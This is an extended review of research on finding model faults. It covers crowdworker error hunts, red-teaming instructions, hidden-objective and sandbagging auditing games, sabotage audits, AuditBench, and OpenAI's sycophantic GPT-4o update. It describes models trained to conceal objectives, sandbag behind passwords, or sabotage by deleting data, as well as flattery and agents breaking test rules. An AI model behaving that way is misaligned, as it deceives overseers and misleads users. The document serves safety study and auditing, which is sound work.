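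One of the models, an early Google language model called BERT, gave exactly the right answer to 32.5% of the ordinary questions and 29.6% of the questions from workers trying to fool it. With about 1,130 questions in each test set, chance could produce a gap of that size. The researchers also kept only passages on which a worker had fooled the model at least once, which would tend to exaggerate the gap. So the challenge, the feedback and the bonus together made little difference to how often the model failed.

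This doesn't contradict the 2011 result, because the errors in that study were much rarer. BERT failed on about two thirds of the ordinary questions, so nobody had to hunt for errors. Only one in nearly 19,000 pages that the hate-page classifier passes is a missed hate page, so a deliberate search helps much more there.

The bonus changed what people asked. In samples of 100 questions, 18 from workers trying to fool BERT required numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary ones. The workers trying to fool BERT also asked fewer questions about dates and people, possibly because they had noticed that the model handled these well. A few ignored an explicit instruction not to ask about the passage itself and asked, for example, which number was one less than the largest number in it. Kaushik and colleagues then trained BERT on each kind of question and tested it on 12 other datasets.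 Training on the ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of them. Errors that people find for a bonus are real, but they are a poor guide to how often a model fails or what it most needs to learn.

### Guiding the search

If workers don't know where a model is overconfident, freedom to look anywhere may not help them much. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) therefore gave workers simple, software-generated rules that approximated when a classifier was confident, for example that a film review containing "best" but not "bad" is positive. Each worker received a rule and a review that fitted it. If the review was actually negative, the worker reported it as an unknown unknown. Otherwise the worker tried to make it negative while still fitting the rule, perhaps by adding that the best part was the closing credits.

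Vandenhof and Law scored each method by the number of unknown unknowns it found, minus the cost of the workers' effort. They compared their method with an algorithm by Lakkaraju and colleagues, which sorts existing items into groups and asks people to check more items from the groups where errors have turned up. Their method scored 67.5% higher than the algorithm on film reviews, 32.1% higher on food reviews and 68.5% higher on text messages.

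Workers who did the same task without seeing a rule did much worse on the food reviews and text messages. On the film reviews the rule made little difference, probably because those rules described the classifier's confident answers poorly. This comparison comes closer than the 2011 experiment to isolating a single cause. Workers who saw a rule had less freedom, since their examples had to fit it, but they found more errors because they knew more about the model. However, the researchers created blind spots by deleting a group of similar examples from the training data, and a simple rule may not describe natural blind spots as well.

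Workers can help find unknown unknowns even when they aren't looking for errors. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, point out that asking workers to produce or search for new images is difficult on a large scale. They instead used captions that five crowdworkers had already written for each picture in an existing collection. For each picture, a program made two lists of the most similar pictures, one based on the captions and the other on the features the classifier relied on. If the lists were very different and the classifier was confident, they treated the picture as a suspected unknown unknown.

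Han and colleagues tested this on a classifier trained only on birds, zebras and trains, using a test set that also contained aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. In each round they added the 100 most suspicious pictures to the training data, labelled from their captions. Accuracy rose from 46% to 82% by the tenth round. The researchers had chosen the missing categories themselves, and the method can find errors only in pictures already in the collection. Even so, the caption writers had no more discretion than the annotators who had to label a tram as a car, truck or bus. They could write "tram" because they were answering an open question.

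### Errors that people can't agree on

Attenberg and colleagues assumed that people who looked at a page would agree on its correct label. A later contest at Google shows how often that assumption fails. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes the contest, in which members of the public searched a large image collection for pictures that people would label correctly and models would confidently get wrong. The organisers set the labels, such as "bird", "muffin" and "nurse", and participants chose which labels to work on and which pictures to submit.

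In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024), ten people submitted 10,668 different pairs of a picture and a label. For 38.5% of the pairs, human raters could not reach a two-thirds majority on whether the label fitted. One difficulty was whether a roast chicken counts as a bird. Of the 6,564 clear cases, 72.8% fooled at least one of six image models and 10.8% fooled all six. There was no random sample of pictures for comparison, so it is hard to know how much the participants' searching contributed to those figures. The search was also uneven, with 26% of the pairs for "bird", perhaps because the collection had many bird pictures that were easy to browse.

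The wording of the question also affected the verdict. Raters judged 8,326 of the pairs twice, once when asked whether the label applied and once when asked whether a machine's answer was correct. The majority verdict changed for 35.8% of them, usually between a clear answer and an ambiguous one. Disagreements like these may help explain why nearly three quarters of the submissions in the hate-speech experiment did not count as errors, even though workers had seen the classifier's answer before submitting.

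One solution is to pay only for errors that other people recognise. In *WinoGAViL* (2022), a game in which crowdworkers wrote clues linking a set of pictures, the bonus rose to 27 cents if a clue completely fooled an AI model but people could still solve it. This discourages workers from submitting cases that are merely confusing, but gives them no reason to report a fault that only an expert would recognise.

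### Searching for errors in newer models

Difficult tests now commonly use instant feedback from models to decide which questions to accept. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of expert-written questions, contributors could submit a question with an exact answer only if every model the organisers tried got it wrong. The mathematics project *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) accepted questions that at most three of its five models could answer. Its contributors chose their own questions, but each question needed a unique, well-defined answer that nobody could guess. This meant that a contributor who noticed that a model wrote unconvincing proofs could not submit that as a fault.

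*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) offered prizes of $250 to $1,000 for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. It received 295 submissions in about five weeks and rewarded nine. Contributors had a great deal of discretion, but the organisers set eight criteria, including novelty, "viral potential" and a scenario that contributors could explain in two or three sentences, so a serious but dull fault would have had little chance of winning. Contributors could also revise an entry until it met the criteria, so the nine winners show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

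AI can also do some of the searching. In *Illuminating Blind Spots*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) showed a text classifier's confident errors to crowdworkers and to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now very old, and asked both to suggest why the errors had happened, think of other weaknesses and write new training examples. Retraining the classifier on the crowdworkers' examples reduced confident errors by 16.8% on average, and retraining it on GPT-3.5's examples reduced them by 19.5%, at less than a tenth of the cost.

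Crowdworkers have chatbots too, which would complicate repeating the 2011 experiment. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, and 44% reported seeing signs of language-model use in text they had collected from crowdworkers. A company that only wants to find its classifier's errors may not mind, because a missed hate page is a real error whether a person or a chatbot found it, but a researcher who wants to know what people can find would have to prevent crowdworkers from using chatbots.

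## Red-teaming: how instructions shape what testers find

The workers in *Beat the Machine* could search the whole web for a classifier's errors. Red-teamers usually have less freedom, because their instructions name the harms to look for and often suggest methods. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 26 interviews and three public events to describe a typical exercise. The organisers gather people, give them access to a system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results. Members of the public who take part can test a system that a company has already built, but they have no say in how it is built.

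### Changing only the instructions

Michael Feffer and colleagues wrote the review of 228 exercises mentioned earlier, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Human testers carried out 38 of the exercises, and the other 190 works describe automated methods. The researchers found that instructions, and the exercises around them, vary along 13 dimensions, including the length of the instructions, the examples and definitions they contain, the expertise they call for, and the time allowed, which ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

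Feffer and colleagues then tested how much some of these differences matter. They took the instructions given to human testers in five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They had an AI model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. For autonomy, the broadest version named only loss of autonomy, the middle version named misuse of intellectual property, and the most detailed version added the example of getting a model to reproduce a long passage from a particular novel.

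That made 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. The same AI model wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them against each of five target models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored every response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
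| Harm named: broadly / in some detail / very precisely | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Examples: with / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm: with / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

All four properties made a statistically significant difference, and the evidence was strongest for length. The researchers suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it knows and long ones give it plenty of material, while medium ones restrict it without giving it enough material to compensate. This guess fits the numbers, but they didn't test it separately.

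The result for precision differed by kind of harm. As the instructions became more precise, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. The harm named in the instructions also changed as they became more precise, and misusing a copyrighted novel has little in common with taking over someone's decisions. Some of the change in success may therefore reflect how well the target models guard against each harm.

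The results for examples and definitions are weaker still, because both came with the original instructions. Anthropic's instructions had examples, Meta's had definitions, the AI Security Institute's had both, and the other two sets had neither. Suppose attacks based on Anthropic's instructions succeeded 27% of the time and attacks based on each of the other four sets succeeded 15% of the time. If each set produced the same number of attacks, the success rate would be 21% with examples and 15% without them. It would be 15% with definitions and 19% without them. Those figures are very close to the real ones, so a single unusually effective set of instructions could have produced both results.

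In a repeat of the experiment, an unnamed, stronger AI model rewrote the instructions and wrote the attacks. The differences were in the same direction as before, but those for examples and definitions were no longer significant after controlling for other differences between the five exercises.

### How large the effect is

To compare the instructions with other choices, Feffer and colleagues estimated how much a typical change would shift the odds of success (successes divided by failures). Naming a different kind of harm shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and attacking a different model by about 1.31. Those factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the harm an exercise focuses on matters nearly as much as the model it tests.

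That conclusion depends on which models the researchers attacked. All five were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and attacks succeeded about 11% of the time on the most resistant and about 20% on the least resistant. When the researchers added a much better defended commercial model as a sixth target, the typical shift between models rose from a factor of 1.31 to about 5.7. The four instruction properties in the table explained only about 6% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded. Rewriting the instructions takes almost no effort, so even a modest gain may be worth having, but a company can't expect it to reveal as much as testing a different model would.

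The experiment has two larger limits for anyone interested in human testers. The first is that AI agents stood in for people, who may get bored, worry about typing something offensive, misread a long page of rules, or ask the organiser what a word means. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can't replace studies with people.

Second, they measured whether attacks aimed at an assigned harm succeeded, but not how often attackers came across a kind of harm that the instructions hadn't mentioned. In the formula from the first section, their success rate is some evidence about *p_in*, the chance of catching a fault that the procedure covers, and almost none about *p_out*. They warn that "an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". This is surely right, but it follows from logic rather than from their results.

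A success could also be trivial. One of the most detailed instructions was to try to extract the passage from the novel, and one of the resulting prompts was a request for a short poem about a hacker, which a model could write without harming anybody.

### Instructions assembled from parts

Google DeepMind has tried steering human testers much more closely. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise from January 2024 in which 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Software assembled the instructions for each conversation from up to five parts: a rule for the chatbot to break, how hard to push, a situation to act out, a topic, and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group. The rules came from a company content policy, and testers could not choose which one to test, though they chose the topic and when to stop. The researchers paid testers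 for their time, so they had no reason to rush.

The argument for so much structure is that testers left to themselves try similar attacks. Weidinger and colleagues point out that testers tend to focus on weaknesses they already know or can easily exploit, and that rewards for easily identified harms can make this worse. Hiring more testers may then produce more of the same attacks.

Assembling the instructions at random can also reveal patterns that nobody could see in a single conversation. The chatbot was more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about some combinations of race and gender, though not significantly more likely to do so about any one race or gender. It produced stereotypes about women of colour more readily than about white men. Testers choosing their own targets would probably not have held enough conversations about each combination to reveal this.

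Weidinger and colleagues compared what testers had probed in STAR and in two earlier exercises with more open-ended instructions: Anthropic's, published in 2022, and a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each exercise, used software to sort them into 20 clusters by meaning, and had reviewers name the clusters.

The three largest clusters held 52% of Anthropic's conversations, 43% of DEF CON's and 56% of STAR's. By this crude measure, STAR's testers bunched together at least as much as the others did, but they did so on the topics the designers wanted, which were gender and race bias, racism and medical questions. Anthropic's testers mostly asked for help with malicious acts, explicit stories and crime. Steering testers this way helps an organisation a lot if it knows which harms it is worried about, but much less if its worries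 are incomplete.

### What users flagged and testers rarely tried

Weidinger and colleagues also compared a fourth set of conversations, which allows a rough check on that. These were real conversations from 2023 in which users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. The table shows five of the 20 clusters, with each cluster's share of its set in brackets.

| Cluster | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
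|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, recommendation | 954 (30%) | 20 (0.5%) | 16 (0.4%) | 52 (1.3%) |
| Image analysis, software | 426 (13%) | 1 (under 0.1%) | 11 (0.3%) | 0 |
| Unable to respond | 168 (5%) | 1 (under 0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) | 0 |
| Gender and race bias | 65 (2%) | 140 (4%) | 45 (1%) | 1,013 (25%) |
| Help with malicious acts | 13 (0.4%) | 797 (21%) | 35 (1%) | 39 (1%) |
| All 20 clusters | 3,165 | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,976 |

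Nearly half of the conversations that users flagged fall into the first three clusters, which hold only about 1% of each red-team set. Users ran into trouble when they asked for advice, but testers hardly ever asked for any. The gap appears in both the open-ended exercises and the structured one, so giving testers more freedom evidently didn't close it.

There seems to be a large gap in coverage, but the table can't prove it. The four sets of conversations involved different models, and a weakness in one model may not exist in another. The exercises also had different aims. STAR's designers were looking for breaches of a safety policy, whereas a user can flag an answer for being wrong, useless or annoying. Bad advice about which laptop to buy, for example, is a fault, but not one that a red team should have spent much time looking for. The clusters group conversations by subject and style,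 so they show what people were talking about when something went wrong, not what the fault was.

The explanation for image analysis is simpler. STAR's testers couldn't upload files, so they couldn't test what a chatbot does with them. The designers set this limit on the exercise when they chose the interface.

I wouldn't dismiss the advice cluster, though. If even a tenth of the 954 flagged conversations involved real harm, that would be 95, more than the 88 advice conversations in all three red-team sets combined. A company could settle this by having independent reviewers separate the harmful conversations from the merely irritating ones, then checking whether red-teamers testing the same model had tried anything similar. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that red-teaming needs more work to cover the failures users meet.

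### Breaches of rules that nobody had assigned

STAR's designers also asked a question that many exercises leave out. After each conversation, the tester recorded whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule or any other rule. The published results on this point cover only the attacks involving demographic groups:

| | Chatbot broke some rule | Chatbot broke the assigned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tester belonged to the group under attack | 41% | 26% |
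| Tester did not belong to it | 35% | 29% |

Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of conversations in which the chatbot broke only a rule that the tester hadn't been asked to test, which was 15% for testers attacking their own group and 6% for the others. The difference between the two kinds of tester could easily be chance. Without the one extra question that went beyond the assigned rule, the form would not have recorded more than a third of the conversations with a breach for testers attacking their own group, and about a sixth for the others.

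These testers were following a procedure, yet they noticed faults outside their assignment when someone asked, though they might not have volunteered them. "Any other rule" meant a rule in the company's policy, so the form had no obvious place for harmful behaviour that the people who wrote the policy hadn't thought of. An open question about anything else that seemed wrong would have been more useful, provided someone read the answers.

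STAR also shows that a person's background can matter even when the role stays the same. Two people rated each conversation, and a third weighed their reasons if they disagreed strongly. Raters who belonged to the group under attack judged that the chatbot had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, while other raters judged that it had in 41%. All of them applied a rule that someone else had written. Some of the disagreement came from the rule's wording, since raters couldn't agree on whether a story containing stereotypes "promotes" them. Raters had to explain their ratings in writing, so the designers could discover that the rule was unclear.

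### A list of areas, with freedom to write the tests

None of this compares structured and open-ended testing with everything else held constant, but an older study comes closer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. It gives testers a list of general abilities to test, such as handling negation or the order of events, and tools for turning one idea into many test sentences, but the testers decide what to write.

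The researchers divided 18 people with some training in language technology into three equal groups and gave them two hours to test a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. One group had no further help, one received short descriptions of the abilities, and one received the descriptions and sentence templates. These are the averages per person:

| | No further help | List of abilities | List and templates |
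|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing, or worse | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the list found two and a half times as many substantial bugs as people without it, although they had more to read in the same two hours. Those without the list kept to a few familiar areas, such as vocabulary and typing errors, much as Weidinger and colleagues would expect. Only one participant had worked on this kind of task before, so the list may have made up for their lack of experience.

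The groups were tiny, and the count of abilities favours people who had seen the list, because the researchers used the same list to classify the tests. The count of bugs is fairer. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but the totals barely changed when a newcomer rated them again.

People using CheckList were also doing a large part of a designer's job, so their results don't show that following procedures is better than designing checks. CheckList names only the areas to test, and every participant had to invent the tests. The checklist in the breast-cancer experiment described earlier, by contrast, named the mass that radiologists had been missing. Together, the people using CheckList wrote tests that its creators had never thought of. A list can evidently widen a search if it shows people where to look but not what they will find.

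Ribeiro and colleagues saw something similar with experts when they spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial product that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The team already tested the product thoroughly and had repeatedly fixed bugs that customers reported. Using the method, it came up with about 30 tests and found many bugs it hadn't known about. It also proposed abilities missing from the list, such as recognising a complaint that depends on an unstated expectation, as when a guest mentions that a room had no air conditioning.

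There was no comparison group, and five hours of concentrated attention might have turned up bugs with any method. But the team members knew the product, chose their own tests and had the authority to fix what they found, which they planned to do in the next version. Crowdworkers given the same list would have lacked that knowledge, freedom and authority.

### Templates, keywords and the power to carry on

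Human red-teamers can use instructions in the same flexible way. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes the KAIST exercise, in which people who had faced stereotypes about Korea's regional universities tested chatbots for those stereotypes. They received templates and a card of suggested strategies. Most struggled at first, improved quickly after their first success, and rewrote the templates using their own experiences of discrimination. They said the templates helped them get a feel for the task, but they wanted examples closer to the subject, including prompts that had worked for other participants.

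Sharing those prompts might well raise the success rate, but it might also lead everyone to try the same thing, just as sample questions led crowdworkers to write similar reading-test questions. Counting only successes would not reveal this loss of variety, so organisers who share examples should also track how many different kinds of fault people find. The work also affected participants, who reported more distress and thought less well of their own group afterwards.

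Weidinger and colleagues accept that tightly specified instructions may make it hard for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest giving them the parameters as starting points. Some expert teams have had far more freedom, including the freedom to choose their own methods.

Red-teamers in ordinary jobs may have much less. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China. One worked at a large social media company on a system that writes comments under users' posts. His team of four divided up a list of keywords they had been given, and he said that their discussions were "limited to the assigned keywords", with no broader goal to discuss. He didn't describe a specific failure that the team missed because of the list, but no one on the team would have been responsible for finding a harmful comment that contained none of the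 keywords.

Few of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed used research on real users to decide what to test. When asked whom they were trying to protect, the interviewees gave vague and differing answers, such as teenagers, gullible people, or customers. Testing often happened just before release, when there was little time to change the product. The interviews covered a small number of people, more than half of whom had done the work for less than a year, and they don't show how often these practices let failures through.

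Even a wide-ranging search needs managers who want the results. A red-teamer at an outsourcing firm told Ren and colleagues about generating false reports of a weather disaster with entertaining details. The leadership first thought the material could help promote the product, but later ordered the team to stop its attacks. "They want the blue team to win," the red-teamer said, meaning the people defending the system.

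## Audits for a hidden objective: teams that chose their own methods

Red-teamers usually know which harm they are looking for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks et al., Anthropic, March 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams of researchers knew only that a model had some concealed objective, and they could look for it using any method their access allowed.

### How Anthropic hid the objective

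Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores answers by predicting how much people will like them. If the reward model has biases, a chatbot can learn to exploit them and earn high scores for answers nobody wants. Marks's team spent months building an extreme case of this. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they taught a version of Claude about a set of 52 invented biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, whether or not it was appropriate. They also trained it to put high scores ahead of what people prefer, and to conceal this when asked.

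Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 using the same three stages. They trained it first on made-up documents describing the biases, then to exploit most of them, and finally to resist attempts to extract the secret. One of the invented biases was an extremely low score for any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so confessing would lower the model's reward. The rebuilt model also exploited five biases that the researchers had left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as a set of habits, and that an auditor could notice one of the habits and still miss the aim.

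### Access and free choice of method

Three of the four teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and a sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. Marks told VentureBeat that such audits took people a few days.

VentureBeat describes two techniques the researchers used, without saying which team used which. One was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to hide its objective when writing as the assistant, but it sometimes revealed the objective when writing as the user. The other was a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into pieces that people can try to interpret. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which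 reports a later repetition with AI auditors, found that such interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to winning.

The exercise filled only half of the table that a comparison of free and fixed methods would need:

| | Weights and training data | Messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Team chose its own methods | 3 of 3 succeeded | 0 of 1 succeeded |
| Team followed a fixed procedure | not tried | not tried |

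The top row is evidence about access. Every team was free to choose its methods, so the exercise can't show whether this helped. Even the evidence about access is thin, because if one of the four teams was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the fourth team. To test free choice, the organisers could have given a fifth team the weights, the data and a list of steps written by someone who didn't know the objective.

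The teams also had advantages that most people who check AI systems lack. They were expert researchers and, unlike the radiologists who overlooked a gorilla in a CT scan, they knew there was something to find. The organisers didn't include a harmless model, so a team that was too ready to suspect one would not have been penalised. Anthropic was waiting for each team's answer, so nobody had to persuade a reluctant manager to listen. In terms of the earlier formula, the exercise measured noticing under very favourable conditions, but not reporting or action.

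### A game with innocent models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a harder game at the UK's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, which could lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Some did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the others did not sandbag. A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. To confuse the blue team, the red team could give any model odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

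The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. It then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get two and a half right on average.

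So a team can have expertise, a wide choice of methods and access to a model's internals, and still do badly. Taylor and colleagues attribute the first result to relying too heavily on transcripts and prompting, since the odd habits made models that weren't sandbagging look as if they were. This was a single team facing opponents who were trying to mislead it, and accidental faults may be easier to find. The team had more time as well as more access on its second attempt, but the method that caught the sandbagger it had missed was possible only with the new access. The team trained the model on a single correct answer and saw the model's score jump.

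That method was more useful as a routine precaution than as a way to detect sandbagging. Training on one correct answer from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too. Someone following a procedure could apply it to every model without a theory about which ones were sandbagging. It requires a test with clear right answers and permission to train the model, and password-locked models may be easier to unlock than ones that sandbag on their own. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

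### AI agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce and differ in skill. So in July 2025 Anthropic gave its hidden-objective model to an AI agent, which could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had used the same game while developing the agent, which may have inflated these figures, but the agent is well over a year old, and current models would probably do better.

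Pooling attempts helps only if there is a way to tell the right answer from the wrong ones. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 75% of the time, but most of the other attempts would be wrong.

An Anthropic experiment from January 2026 shows how a good finding can get lost. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. They didn't train the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. Petri, the automated tester Anthropic uses before releasing models, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 preset instructions. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

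Samuel Bowman, one of the researchers, does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits. He had two hours to classify five models without knowing which was which. He got all five right, largely by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. Many of the incriminating transcripts scored highly for "unprompted bizarre behaviour", a category that isn't specific to sabotage.

The preset instructions had already produced clear evidence against all three saboteurs, and the software had almost always flagged it in its notes on individual transcripts. But the software lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of them showing milder misbehaviour, so one part of the program in effect failed to escalate it to another. Anthropic's staff had designed a procedure that collected the right evidence but summarised it badly, and a person who was free to choose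 what he read made up for that flaw.

The gap looks easy to close now that it is known, since a designer could add a step that shows a person the worst transcripts. Bowman's success therefore doesn't show that this kind of audit will always depend on experts being free to choose their methods. He was also only one auditor, and the saboteurs he was looking for sometimes stated their intentions outright. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that resembles honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

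### Preset tests and open investigation

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison so far in *AuditBench*. They studied 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. For each, they used two methods to train the behaviour into a model and two to train the model to deny it, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In every run, it could chat freely with the model and made ten guesses at the end. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

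| What the agent had besides free chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Petri transcripts from preset instructions | 30.9% |
| One of three prompting tools, which the agent had to operate itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| One of the same three tools, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |

The preset transcripts made the agent slightly worse overall, but the effect depended on the behaviour. With the transcripts, the agent identified models that agree with users even when the users are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 without. When the agent read the summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used the questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.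 Most of the preset instructions concerned opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. They seem to have narrowed the agent's search, much as sample questions narrowed what crowdworkers wrote.

Leaving everything to the agent didn't work well either. One of the prompting tools makes the model continue a piece of plain text, outside the usual chat format, which can bring out things it hides in conversation. In two thirds of the runs that offered this tool, the agent never used it. When another model wrote varied prompts for the tool and returned all the results together, success rose to 58%. The agent could still give a hint about what to try, and it decided which results to pursue. The best arrangement in the experiment therefore combined a fixed routine, which supplied the variety, with an open investigation that followed up the results. No agent worked from a fixed routine alone, so the experiment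 doesn't show how well that would have worked.

These gains also came mostly from models trained on documents describing their own behaviour. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training to deny their behaviour, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier, because nine can be wrong without penalty. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to depend less on having the tools run for them.

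Tools for looking inside the model improved audits of the easier models and slightly worsened audits of the others. In the 2025 exercise, by contrast, the teams with access to the model's internals won. But those teams also had training data, which none of the *AuditBench* tools searched, and the data may explain much of their success.

### Making open search repeatable

A checklist of the winning techniques might fail even on a similar model. Making the original hidden-objective model write the user's next message revealed something about the reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples, and making it continue a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried both techniques on the close copy they had built, the rates dropped to nearly zero.

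Another approach is to specify a search method and leave open what it will find. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) do this for a character specification, a list of principles that a model should follow. They took 12 principles from an Anthropic document, including that the assistant should not be racist, encourage illegal behaviour or imply that it has a life history. Their method searches for categories of user query that lead a model to break a principle, because queries in a category such as "asks about the disadvantages of Paris" will come up again after release, whereas one exact prompt probably won't.

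The researchers trained one model to propose categories and another to write realistic queries within a category, using 1.4 million queries from public datasets. A third model scores how badly each answer breaks the principle. If *r* is that score, the score of a category *c* is the average over *k* = 16 queries *x* and the answers *y* that they receive:

R(c) = (1/k) × [r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(x_k, y_k)]

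One version of the search uses reinforcement learning to train the first model to propose higher-scoring categories. The other version, which needs no training, starts with queries from random categories and keeps the five that drew the worst answers. A language model describes what the five have in common, and this description becomes a new category. The program then tries queries from parts of that description and from new random categories, again keeps the five with the worst answers, and repeats. This search quickly settles near its starting point, so the researchers run 15 at once, a remedy much like the one Anthropic used for its fixated agents.

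Each search could send about 100,000 queries to the model under test. One test used a small Llama model and the principle against threatening humanity or advocating AI supremacy. The worst category that random sampling found scored 2.87 on average, while the two search methods reached 11.7 and 10.9. The units are arbitrary, but both methods beat random sampling in every setting that Rahn and colleagues tried. They did not compare the methods with human red-teamers.

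Some of the discoveries would have been hard to list in advance. When asked for a numbered list of prison survival tools, GPT-4.1 mini suggested an improvised blade and a homemade lockpick. Claude Sonnet 4, asked for an essay about the Spring Festival, reminisced about a childhood in China. Rahn and colleagues point out that the language, format and topic of a query can combine in unexpected ways. For example, a request for a timeline of future technology was far more likely to draw predictions of AI rule if it was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. Somebody still has to read the results, because it is debatable whether a forecast like that advocates anything, and a search for the highest score will also find responses that the scoring model judges too harshly.

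The method starts from what users ask, so it should cover everyday requests, such as requests for advice, that red-teamers rarely tried. But it uses only the opening message of each conversation, so it would miss a model that behaves well at first and changes later, like the one in *AuditBench* that becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on.

It also needs somebody to name the principle first. The designers have to foresee that encouraging crime is a fault, but they don't have to foresee the prison question. The search should therefore catch more of the faults the procedure covers, because it can reach circumstances that nobody thought to test. But a harmful answer that breaks none of the 12 principles would get no score, and the search would move away from it. Rahn and colleagues suggest that developers use the discovered categories to revise the specification or create new training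 data, but left both for later work.

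## Two OpenAI incidents in which staff noticed a problem and work went on

Catching a failure requires people to notice it, report it and act on it, so even excellent methods for finding faults are not enough. In two incidents at OpenAI, staff noticed a problem but work continued, and what went wrong was mostly in the later steps. In April 2025, some of its testers had doubts about a model before it was released. In May and June 2026, its staff saw AI agents breaking the rules of their tests, weeks before those agents attacked another company.

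### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery and agreement. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update got through these checks:

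| Check before release | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves and feels in use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
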